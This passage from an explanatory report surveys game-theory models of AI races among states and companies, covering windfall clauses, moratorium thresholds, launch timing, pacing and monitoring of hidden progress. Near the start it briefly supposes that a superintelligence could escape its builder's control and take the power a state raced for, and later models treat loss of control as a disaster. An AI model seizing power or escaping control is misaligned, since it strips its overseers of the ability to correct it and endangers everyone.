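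The political scientist James Fearon, whom the paper cites, argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome. Others expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it can give a lasting advantage. The paper adds that the first state to build superintelligence might not control it, in which case the AI could end up with the power the state had raced to obtain.

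Cyberattacks are the closest thing to a present-day test. In August 2026 a British government institute put the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). By October, Epoch AI had shown that the open model GLM 5.3 could study security fixes for Firefox that users had not yet received and turn them into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. An attack capability that is exclusive today may therefore be available to almost anyone within a year, and a state that wanted to turn its lead into permanent power would have to act before then. Fast copying makes a decisive advantage less likely but doesn't rule it out, because that might be enough time for a single disabling strike, and superintelligence could differ greatly from current models.

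### Why a false belief can keep a race going

The evidence for a market with one winner is weak, and the other two claims are about AI that nobody has built yet. Developers may race anyway, because their decisions depend on the prize they expect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the mere possibility of taking over the world could set off an arms race between states.

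In the assurance game described earlier, one developer's belief in a great prize can be enough to make both developers race. Mutual restraint gave each a payoff of 3 and racing alone gave 2, so two developers who trusted each other would both hold back. Now suppose one of them thinks there is a probability q that racing alone would win a great prize and raise that payoff to 4. Its expected payoff from racing alone is 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q. If q is above one half, this is more than 3, and the developer will race whatever its rival does. If the rival knows what the first developer believes, it will race too, even if it is certain that there is no such prize, because restraining alone gives 0 and mutual racing gives 1.

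Two developers can end up racing even if neither believes in the prize. The belief threshold in that game was one half, so both will race if each thinks the other is more likely than not to believe in it. Because both race, neither learns what it would have gained by racing alone, so the race doesn't correct the mistake.

When companies spend money because they believe the leader will take most of the payoff, the spending gives them another reason to hurry. AP reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. The $70 billion is most of a year's revenue at the company's October rate. A slowdown that stopped its revenue growing would now be very expensive, whether or not coming first brings a special reward.

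### The windfall clause

If the size of the prize drives the race, developers could agree in advance to share it. In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a promise by AI companies to give a large part of any extreme profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to the Armstrong model, in which the developer ahead in capability cuts its safety to stop the runner-up from overtaking.

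The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Developers may value the good causes less than they value keeping the money, and d measures how much less: at d = 0 giving the money away is as good as keeping it, and at d = 1 it is as bad as a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 − τd. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), where e is enmity, or how much it minds losing. The difference between winning and losing therefore falls from e to (1 − τ)e. As before, the leader chooses the highest safety that gives the runner-up no reason to undercut it, which is now

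s = Δ(1 − τd) / ((1 − τ)e), capped at 1.

In the earlier example with a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety was 0.3. If the winner has to give away half the prize and d is 0.2, the leader's safety rises to 0.54. The runner-up now gets something from the leader's success, so it is less willing to risk a disaster to win. The leader gains too, because a 54% chance of collecting half the prize is worth more to it than a 30% chance of collecting all of it. Its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.9 × 0.54, or about 0.49.

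Developers that sign before they know who is ahead have to compare averages. The clause has the same effect on their behavior as reducing enmity from e to e′ = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). With n developers, the expected payoff of each is

(1 − τd) × S(e′) × (1 − e′(n − 1)/n),

where S(e′) is the average safety of the winner at that level of enmity. The first factor is the cost of giving money away, and the others are what each developer gains from a safer and less lopsided race. For two developers who know each other's capabilities, with e at 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2, the formula gives these results:

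| Dislike of giving (d) | Share pledged (τ) | Risk of disaster | Expected payoff of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 23% | 0.578 |
| 0.2 | Half | 13% | 0.672 |
| 0.2 | All | 0% | 0.800 |
| 0.4 | Half | 15% | 0.575 |
| 0.4 | All | 0% | 0.600 |
| 0.6 | Half | 17% | 0.478 |
| 0.6 | All | 0% | 0.400 |

When d is 0.4, developers are slightly worse off pledging half the prize than pledging nothing, but better off pledging all of it. Pledging half reduces the prize's value by a fifth and removes only about a third of the risk, while pledging all of it reduces the value by two fifths and removes all the risk. Developers gain from a full pledge if d is below about 0.42. With five developers, the limit rises to 0.67 because the race without a pledge is much more dangerous.

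Each developer would still prefer its rivals to sign while it stayed out, so the paper suggests that the clause should bind nobody until every competitor has joined. According to the paper, a developer that finds itself ahead usually would not want to leave, although it might want to give away less. The leader in the earlier example would do best with a pledge of about 74%, just enough for it to choose complete safety and still win.

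### Would the winner pay?

That result applies to a leader that is still racing. Once it has won, it no longer benefits from a safer race, and it gains by keeping the money. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* acknowledges that a winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The clause is therefore least reliable when the winner has a decisive strategic advantage, which is also when the prize is largest. Doubt about whether the winner will pay weakens the clause long before anyone wins. If developers think there is only a 40% chance that the winner will pay, a promise of half the prize affects them like a promise of a fifth, and the leader's safety in the example rises to 0.36 instead of 0.54.

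The promise may also cost more than it did in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues argued that companies would give up little by signing, because extreme profits were so unlikely. According to Landymore, investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public in November 2026, even though it was losing money. They were paying for large future profits, and a windfall clause might give some of those profits away.

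The model also assumes that the winner can give away part of the prize. This is true of money, but not of the prestige of being first, a founder's power to decide how the technology develops, or a government's military lead. If profits are only a quarter of what developers are racing for, promising all of them amounts to promising a quarter of the prize, and the leader's safety in the example rises only from 0.3 to 0.38.

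## How dangerous must a race be before stopping serves a rival's own interest?

A pledge to share the prize is worth little if the winner may break it. Even without a pledge, rivals could have reason to hold back if a disaster would hurt them badly enough. Roussel and colleagues worked out how harmful a disaster would have to be for two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause.

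Roussel and colleagues set the value of winning safely at 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −C. Armstrong and colleagues' race corresponds to C = 0, where a disaster is as bad as losing everything to a rival, but Roussel and colleagues also allow a disaster to be far worse than that.

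The paper assumes that a winner that paused always keeps control, while a winner that raced keeps it with probability s, set at 0.85. The 15% risk is a judgment. The paper notes that median expert forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and uses a higher figure to cover outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. "Pause" here means continuing more slowly and with every precaution, so a pausing state can still win the race.

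### When a moratorium can hold

If both states make the same choice, the one that is ahead wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead and σ is technological uncertainty. Level states have a 50% chance each. A lead of 0.1 gives a 73% chance when σ is 0.1, and 62% when σ is 0.2. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5, which raises a level state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

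In the formula, one of the two states always wins, so σ measures how much the outcome depends on luck. Roussel and colleagues instead describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

For two level states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the model gives each state these payoffs:

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
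| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, they are in an assurance game, and each should pause if it is at least 48% confident that the other will. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does.

The exact borders come from two formulas. Let Q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. It prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

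C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))Q / (1 − s) − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ sW(e^B − 1)Q / (1 − s) − 1.

For evenly matched states, these risk thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. A moratorium is an equilibrium once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but holding back becomes each side's best choice regardless of what the other does only when losing control is almost nine times as bad. Between the two thresholds, a state's best choice depends on how confident it is that its rival will hold back, and the confidence it needs falls as the danger grows. At C = 5, it needs to be only 20% confident.

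Both thresholds fall if the winner's advantage shrinks. With W at 0.7, they are 0.81 and 5.91. More luck lowers the higher threshold even more, because racing then improves the odds of winning by less. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the thresholds are 0.76 and 2.16.

A gap between the states changes the picture in a less obvious way:

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | A moratorium can hold if C is above | It is the only equilibrium if C is above |
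|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

A leader will probably win anyway, so it pauses readily. A laggard will probably lose unless it races, so it takes a greater danger to stop it. With a lead of 0.2 and C between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Once the danger is great enough to stop the laggard, the laggard doesn't need to trust the leader, because it knows that the leader will pause in any case. Roussel and colleagues write that the temptation to sprint peaks when states are neck and neck. Their own formulas show that a moratorium between evenly matched states becomes possible at a lower level of danger than between these unequal ones, but becomes certain only at a much higher level.

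### What if pausing means stopping?

The threshold of 8.86 exists only because a state that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of winning. If it won, it would do so with a safe system, so that chance lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. If the state stopped work completely, its rival would certainly win and the risk would stay at 15%. The state would give up its chance of winning without making anybody safer, so it would do better to race no matter how large C was.

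A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, uses a model of this kind. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control, which is a disaster. When disaster is k times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers mutual restraint to building alone once the risk of disaster exceeds 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post replies to a writer who said a deal would need a risk "well north of 50%", which is about right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

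At a risk of 15%, rivals could stop together under the post's formula only if a disaster would be at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. Roussel and colleagues' figure of 1.59 becomes 4.2 on the same scale, which measures from the midpoint between victory and defeat. Their figure is lower because a state that races alone can still lose in their model. The two models therefore roughly agree about when rivals could stop together, but in the post's model no risk short of certainty makes it worthwhile to stop alone. The post's author adds, however, that a high enough risk could justify stopping alone if the loser's AI could also cause the disaster, because stopping would then remove a source of danger.

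The value of k is open to dispute. One commenter objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to defeat aging might think racing could determine whether they die or live more or less forever. Such a leader could value winning nearly as much as avoiding a disaster.

### Launching before the rival does

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* deals with a later stage, when two states are already racing to AGI and each must decide when to launch it. Waiting gives safety researchers more time. After τ years of research, a launch is safe with probability

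π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is the speed at which they learn. If λ is 0.2 a year, the chance of a safe launch is 18% after one year, 63% after five and 80% after eight.

AGI has a value of V, which changes unpredictably as the technology develops. Launching costs I and has a probability 1 − π of causing a catastrophe, which would do D in damage to each state. In a pure winner-take-all race, the state that launches first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other can expect −(1 − π)D. Both payoffs include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so it doesn't affect the choice between going first and going second. Going first is better once V is above I/π, however large D is. But launching has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The range between those two values is the suicide region, where states launch at an expected loss.

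Suppose that π is 80%, I is 8 and D is 100. Going first beats going second once V passes 10, but a launch breaks even only when V reaches 35. At V = 20, a state that launches expects to lose 12, and one that lets its rival launch expects to lose 20. If D doubles, those losses become 32 and 40. The difference is still 8, so the extra danger gives neither state a reason to wait. It raises the break-even point to 60, which widens the suicide region.

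The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not launch survives. If waiting carried no penalty in the example, neither state would launch below 35, and doubling D would raise that threshold to 60.

If neither launched at V = 20, both would get zero, which is better than losing 12. Standard reasoning about timing games explains why they might not manage to wait. Above 35, launching brings a gain, so each state expects the other to launch. A state that foresees this would rather launch at 34 and lose 0.8 than wait and lose 20. Its rival foresees that too and prefers to launch at 33. The same reasoning applies at each lower value down to 10, where going first loses 20, the same as going second. An agreement to wait would therefore have to last until a launch was good for both states. If it ended sooner, each would expect the other to rush to launch at the end,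 and the agreement would fail from the start.

How common is this trap? Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derived the exact condition for a suicide region to exist:

(1 − π)D > IS / (1 − 2S),

where S is the share of the prize that goes to the second state. If S is zero, any risk of catastrophe creates such a region. That makes its existence a weak finding, and what matters is whether the value of AGI falls inside it. *Strategic Preemption* puts the race between the United States and China there, but does so by placing a dot on a diagram, without estimates of V, π or D.

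The paper's remedies change the payoffs. In the example, the region would close if the second state were guaranteed 42% of the prize, or if whoever launches were liable for 200 (twice D) on top of its own losses. This liability would raise the point at which states launch to 60, the best level for the two of them together. The paper acknowledges that nobody could put up twice the losses from global ruin, and considers liability most effective for disasters that people survive. It proposes that developers lose their collateral for any launch without a safety certificate, but under its formula they would lose it only if the AI proved unsafe. If they lost it for every uncertified launch, 40 would be enough in the example instead of 200.

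Kapelko proposes a go-between that would help developers share computing power and data, charge them according to how much each deal speeds up the race, and spend the money on safety research. With enough deals, π would rise until the region closed. Kapelko also proves that the scheme cannot succeed if too much of that research makes AI more capable, in which case expanding the scheme would make matters worse.

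### Which assumption makes the difference?

Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium becomes more likely as states take the danger more seriously. But *Strategic Preemption* predicts that even a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) derive both results from one simple model. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, each bears an expected loss of c. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates has a probability x, less than one half, of reaching AGI first.

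If the rival accelerates, the country bears c whatever it does. The danger drops out of its decision, just as in *Strategic Preemption*, and accelerating is better because it improves the odds of being first. If the rival develops normally, the country can still avoid c by doing the same. It prefers to do so when

c > (0.5 − x)(A − B).

With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, for instance, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if c is above 2.4.

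The disagreement is mostly about whether a state should assume that its rival will race ahead. *Strategic Preemption* does, on the grounds that the race has already begun and the opponent will accelerate by default. Roussel and colleagues treat the rival's choice as open. At V = 20 in the launch example, both states would prefer that nobody launched, and each would hold back if it were sure the other would never launch first, which makes this an assurance game. On that reading, a moratorium could work in what *Strategic Preemption* calls a suicide region, but neither state trusts it.

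Other models of the race between states also find that shared danger can make an agreement possible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the option of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry worse, but adding cumulative existential risk could create conditions for cooperation. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives an example in which the risk of catastrophe is at least 10% and the value of winning is at most 1.5. An agreement is then stable unless a state that breaks it has at least a 74% chance of winning the race. All these results depend on there being a real possibility that the rival will hold back.

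Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters from experts, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are evidence of concern, but C measures the harm from a disaster relative to the benefit of winning. If leaders come to see superintelligence as twice as dangerous and twice as valuable, C does not change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that the perceived value of winning has risen too.

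### When rivals disagree about the danger

Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C and leave differing beliefs to future work. Abraham and colleagues also assume that countries see the risks the same way. Their models can still show the effects of disagreement.

Suppose that, in Roussel and colleagues' main case, one of two level states thinks losing control would be five times as bad as winning is good (a C of 5), while the other thinks the two are equal in size (a C of 1). As with a mistaken belief in a great prize, one state is enough to make both race. The less worried state races whatever the other does, and the more worried one would pause alone only if its C were above 8.86. Persuading the more worried state to worry more therefore changes nothing until its C passes that point, and even then the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to 12%.

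States can also agree about how bad a disaster would be but disagree about how likely it is. For the same boost in speed from racing, a state that puts the risk at 15% will join a moratorium once C reaches 1.6. A state that puts it at 5% will join only once C reaches 6.8, and at 2% the threshold is 18.4. Differences of this size are common among well-informed people. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk of doom at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero".

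Mistakes about who is ahead can be just as damaging. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to judge the balance of power differently. If two evenly matched states agree that C is 2, that is high enough for a moratorium. But if each wrongly believes it leads by 0.1, it will expect its rival to reject a pause, because a state that far behind would need a C of 2.79 to accept one. The two states then race even though they wanted to stop.

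A more dangerous disagreement is about who would be safer. *Strategic Preemption* calls it the saviour's trap. If a state thinks that its own launch would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival, the catastrophe terms no longer cancel. In a winner-take-all race, it prefers to go first once V is above

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

In the earlier example, the state launched first at V = 10. If it thinks its own launch has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has 75%, it will launch at V = 3.75. If it puts its rival's chance at 72%, it will launch even if AGI is worth nothing, to keep the rival from going first. Both sides can reason this way, though at most one can be right that it is the safer developer. The paper finds the same logic in public statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who have each justified joining or speeding up the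 race by saying that a responsible developer needs to be in the lead.

*Strategic Preemption* links this trap to the "unilateralist's curse". *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) described this curse for people who all want the common good. When any one of them can take a step that affects everybody, the group takes it more often than is best, because only the most optimistic member has to favor it. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a launch safe, there is a 41% chance that at least one will go ahead. Honest errors are enough to produce the curse, but the trap arises only when each side trusts itself more than its rival. Consulting the others before acting would help against the curse, but much less against the trap if each side discounts what the other says about safety.

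Greater fear makes the trap worse. With D at 100, a state will launch a worthless AGI only if it thinks it is at least eight percentage points safer than its rival. If a warning shot convinces the state that D is 200, it will launch if it thinks it is at least four points safer.

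## Can two profit-seeking firms hold each other to a slower pace?

Most of the models so far give each side a single decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can respond to each other at every moment. The firms care only about profit, and no government or contract restrains them. The question is whether they would choose pacing, which means developing AI more slowly than they could so that safety work can keep up.

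### Speed, safety and profit

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (which Fudenberg and Koh call racing). A firm's capability is its speed added up over time, so racing for one unit of time adds one unit of capability, and pausing leaves capability unchanged.

The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety work can handle. It rises at a constant speed g, whatever the firms do. With g at 0.5, the threshold rises half as fast as a racing firm's capability. Two firms that are level with the threshold can stay there by both moving at speed g.

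There is no danger as long as the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm is above the threshold, not on how fast it is advancing. If the firm pauses there, the danger therefore continues until safety catches up.

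A firm's profits grow at α times its own speed minus β times its rival's speed. If α is 2 and β is 1, profits grow at a rate of 1 when both firms race and 0.5 when both pace. The firm that falls behind still earns something, so the contest is milder than a winner-take-all race.

If r is the rate at which firms discount future profits, pacing together forever is worth

1 / (r − g(α − β))

to each firm, as a multiple of its current profits. Racing together forever against a constant hazard λ is worth

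1 / (r − (α − β) + λ).

When r is 3, pacing is worth 0.4. Racing is worth 0.5 if there is no danger, but 0.345 if the hazard is 0.9 (a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time).

In practice the hazard might rise as the firms move further past the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarize any such pattern by its effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to the firms as the rising hazard does. In their main example, the hazard starts at zero and rises by about 6.4 for each unit of capability above the threshold, but the effective hazard is only 0.9 because impatient firms give most weight to the early part of the race, when the danger is still low.

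### Three regions

Suppose that both firms start level with each other and with the safety threshold. What they do then depends on where the effective hazard lies between two cutoffs:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing |
| Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing the two formulas above. By pacing together, the firms give up some growth in profits, (1 − g)(α − β), and avoid the hazard. If the hazard is smaller than the growth they give up, both would rather race.

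The upper cutoff is the hazard above which a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival never does. If the leader slows to the pace of safety for a moment, it avoids the hazard but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. The harm its rival does to its profits doesn't affect this comparison, because the rival races either way. Above the cutoff, racing forever therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

These risk thresholds resemble the two that Roussel and colleagues found for states. The middle region is an assurance game, because pacing and racing are both stable but both firms prefer pacing. None of the three regions is a prisoner's dilemma, because when racing is the only equilibrium in the table, the firms also prefer it to pacing.

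At a hazard of 0.4, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 33%. Both firms still prefer to race, because in the model they lose only their profits in a disaster. The public may not share that preference. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

The middle region exists because each firm takes business from the other. The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it would be zero if β were zero. If β rose from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, because two firms that gain mostly at each other's expense gain little when both race, but the upper cutoff would stay at 1. Fiercer competition would therefore make it much easier for firms to agree that they should pace, but it would not remove the equilibrium in which they race.

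### Why a leader will not slow down alone

Fudenberg and Koh show how firms can get stuck in that equilibrium with an example from the middle region, where the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is on the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the pace of safety while the rival races, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then the leader's profits stand still, because its own progress adds to them exactly as fast as its rival's progress takes away. What happens next decides whether slowing down was worthwhile:

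| Leader's choice | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| Race at once | 0.3448 |
| Slow down until the rival catches up, then both race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down until the rival catches up, then both pace | 0.3699 |

Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader if the rival will also slow down once it catches up, but not if the rival will keep racing, because the leader then gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. The slowdown looks the same in both cases, so the leader has to decide based on what it expects the rival to do.

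By these figures, the leader should slow down if it thinks there is at least a 17% chance that its rival will pace after catching up. That threshold rises quickly with the lead, reaching 48% for a lead of 0.2. If the hazard is a constant 0.9, a leader more than about 0.29 ahead would race forever, even if it were certain that its rival would pace after catching up, because the rival would take too long to catch up and the leader would lose too much by waiting.

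So a large lead is an obstacle to pacing in this model. Armstrong and colleagues found the reverse, that a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is. Their leader needs only to stay in front, whereas a leader that paces here loses its lead. The rival also has a reason to hurry beyond its own sales, because the leader is more willing to slow down when the gap is smaller.

### Pacing has to start in time

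All of this assumes that the technology has not already passed the safety threshold. If it has, the firms must pause and wait for the threshold to catch up, and they remain in danger while they wait. In the model, two level firms facing a constant hazard of 0.9 prefer waiting only if they are less than about 0.06 above the threshold, and otherwise prefer to race forever. The threshold rises by 0.06 in 0.12 units of time.

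A much greater danger hardly makes firms more willing to wait. Even with a hazard of 5, far above the upper cutoff, level firms give up on waiting once they are more than 0.17 above the threshold. A profit-maximizing firm in that position expects disaster before safety catches up, and would rather make money in the meantime. The "pacing" region in the table therefore applies only to firms that start close to the threshold.

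When the hazard rises with distance, a leader slightly above the threshold may also race a little further before pausing for its rival. This earns it some extra profit from its lead but puts both firms in more danger.

### Do faster safety research and patience help?

A firm that paces itself to safety research gives up less growth when that research is faster. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, racing is the only equilibrium if g is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.55, pacing is also an equilibrium, and above 0.55, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.56 would therefore keep the firms from getting stuck in a permanent race.

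But speeding up safety does not always end the race. If the hazard rises steadily with distance above the threshold, faster safety also makes racing less dangerous, because racing firms pull away from the threshold more slowly. In the example, if the hazard rises by less than about 4 per unit of capability, racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1.

Patience helps for a different reason. When danger grows over the course of a race, a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, patience doesn't move either cutoff.

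If firms are so patient that r + λ is less than α, a firm's discounted profits rise while it races and its rival waits, even after allowing for the danger. Fudenberg and Koh prove that two such firms in the middle region can take turns at racing and both earn more than they would by pacing. This form of cooperation is more dangerous than pacing, so an arrangement that benefits two AI companies may not be safe.

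### The threat to start racing again

In the middle region, a firm that promised to pace no matter what would give the other firm a reason to race. With a hazard of 0.9, racing against a firm that will never respond is worth 0.417, compared with 0.4 for pacing alongside it. The firms keep to a slower pace because each is ready to speed up if the other does.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, an unconditional commitment to caution is enough to slow rivals down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the commitment has to be conditional, or the rival will exploit it.

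The simplest form of this threat is a grim trigger: both firms pace until one of them races, and then both race forever. If each firm can see the other's capability at once, a firm that breaks away immediately faces a racing rival, so it gets only the value of mutual racing, 0.345 in the example, instead of 0.4. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the threat can sustain pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as mutual racing. This holds for many kinds of profit function, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α.

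That ceiling makes the threat believable. Below it, racing is a firm's best response to a racing rival, so carrying out the threat is in the firm's own interest. The racing equilibrium that can trap the firms also serves as the punishment that deters them from racing. Above the ceiling, a firm might not want to carry out the threat, but a firm pacing at the threshold doesn't need to be threatened, because it no longer gains by breaking away.

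Under a grim trigger, though, both firms would still gain by returning to pacing after a small breach, so a firm might cheat a little and count on its rival to forgive it. Fudenberg and Koh's main pacing strategy avoids some of this difficulty because its punishment is not permanent. When one firm gets ahead, the other races until it catches up, and the two return to pacing if they are still close enough to the threshold. Cheating brings only a temporary lead and a period of danger, which is enough to deter a firm as long as its rival sees the cheating.

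### How long can a firm hide its progress?

Companies usually use AI systems internally before releasing them. In another version of the model, each firm's progress stays hidden for a time L, after which the firm deploys the new system and its rival learns of it. In this version, only deployed systems bring in profits or cause danger.

A firm that stops pacing can now build up a lead before its rival reacts. Since the two race at the same speed afterwards, the rival never closes the gap. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the value of cheating is

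B(L) = 0.4167 − 0.0718e^(−2.4L).

Cheating would be worth 0.345, the value of mutual racing, if the rival found out at once (L = 0), and 0.417 if it never found out. Pacing is worth 0.4, and B(L), the value of cheating, reaches 0.4 when L is about 0.61. At longer delays, joint pacing is not an equilibrium. With a delay of 0.61, the cheat would be 0.30 ahead in capability when its rival found out, which would make its profits about 36% higher than in a level race for as long as both survived.

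The same calculation gives the longest delay at other hazards:

| Constant hazard | Longest delay at which pacing can hold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 1 or more | Any |

Once the hazard reaches 1, a firm gains nothing by cheating, even if its rival never finds out. At every lower hazard secrecy matters, especially when the danger is only just great enough for the firms to want a slower pace. The longest delay increases when the firms are more patient. At a hazard of 0.9, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 extends it from 0.61 to 0.98.

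Secrecy also brings back the prisoner's dilemma. If a breach takes too long to detect, both firms still prefer pacing to racing, but each would gain by secretly breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their progress before deployment, for instance through an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor with continuing access to the company). The evaluator would only need to reveal a breach soon enough for the other firm to respond.

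Converting the tolerable delay of 0.61 into months depends on the length of a unit of time. At an ordinary discount rate of 10% a year, a rate of 3 per unit makes the unit 30 years long. The tolerable delay would then be about 18 years and the hazard 3% a year, but a firm racing against a stationary rival would increase its profits by only about 7% a year, far slower than the AI industry has been growing. If profits and dangers moved ten times as fast, and firms discounted the future ten times as heavily, the tolerable delay would be a tenth as long. The example shows how the limit depends on the danger, but it can't be used to estimate how many months of secrecy real companies could tolerate.

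The assumption that hidden models are harmless also matters. If a model could cause a disaster before its release, cheating would be less attractive, because the cheating firm would run that risk before earning anything from the model. But the other firm would be exposed to a danger it couldn't see.

### Can monitoring keep up?

Fudenberg and Koh's tolerable delay stays the same for as long as the firms keep to the slower pace. Gan (2026) finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the tolerable delay shrinks during a pause between two rival countries. Both countries stop advancing their capabilities but keep adding computing power, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster either could advance if it secretly resumed. In Gan's example, the follower begins six months behind. It would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it started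 a year in, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

In this model, a country's secret advance may or may not be discovered in time, and the countries pay for monitoring to make discovery more likely. Each country gets 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1 from an open race. A country that is caught in time ends up in the race, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. As the time available shrinks, the countries must pay for more intensive monitoring to keep the chance that high. After 18.9 months, the cost exceeds the 1.5 that each gains by cooperating instead of racing. Halving the price of monitoring would extend the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling the price would rule out an agreement from the start.

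The threat to start again must be believable here too, and it is, because a country that restarts gets 1 from the race, while one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with the monitoring.

Gan chose these payoffs for illustration and says there is no evidence to guide the choice of two of the values behind them. The result also depends on a temporary lead being very valuable. In the example, a follower that cheated from the start of a three-year pause would overtake the leader for a while, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If only finishing first mattered, the leader would have little to fear from this follower.

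Faster discovery can even do harm when the firms distrust each other. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, models such firms and assumes that a firm that stops can never restart. In one example, each firm sees only an 8% chance that its rival is rational enough ever to stop. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, the firms may either stop together or race forever. Shortening that delay to one unit makes them certain to race forever, but at half a unit, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

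The middle case fails because a firm that learns sooner what its rival has done loses little by racing until it sees the rival stop. If both firms wait for that, neither stops. When the delay is shorter still, stopping first becomes worthwhile because a rational rival will follow almost at once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a shorter delay never hurts, but the firms there can restart and neither doubts that the other is rational. Better monitoring is less likely to backfire for companies that can resume work easily than for ones that would have to dismantle a program they could not rebuild.

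### Two firms that agree about the danger

The two firms also agree about how dangerous the technology is. If they disagreed, one unworried firm could make both race, as with the states discussed earlier. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.4 values racing at 0.417 and pacing at 0.4, so it races. A rival that puts the hazard at 0.9 then does best to race too, because 0.9 is below the upper cutoff of 1.

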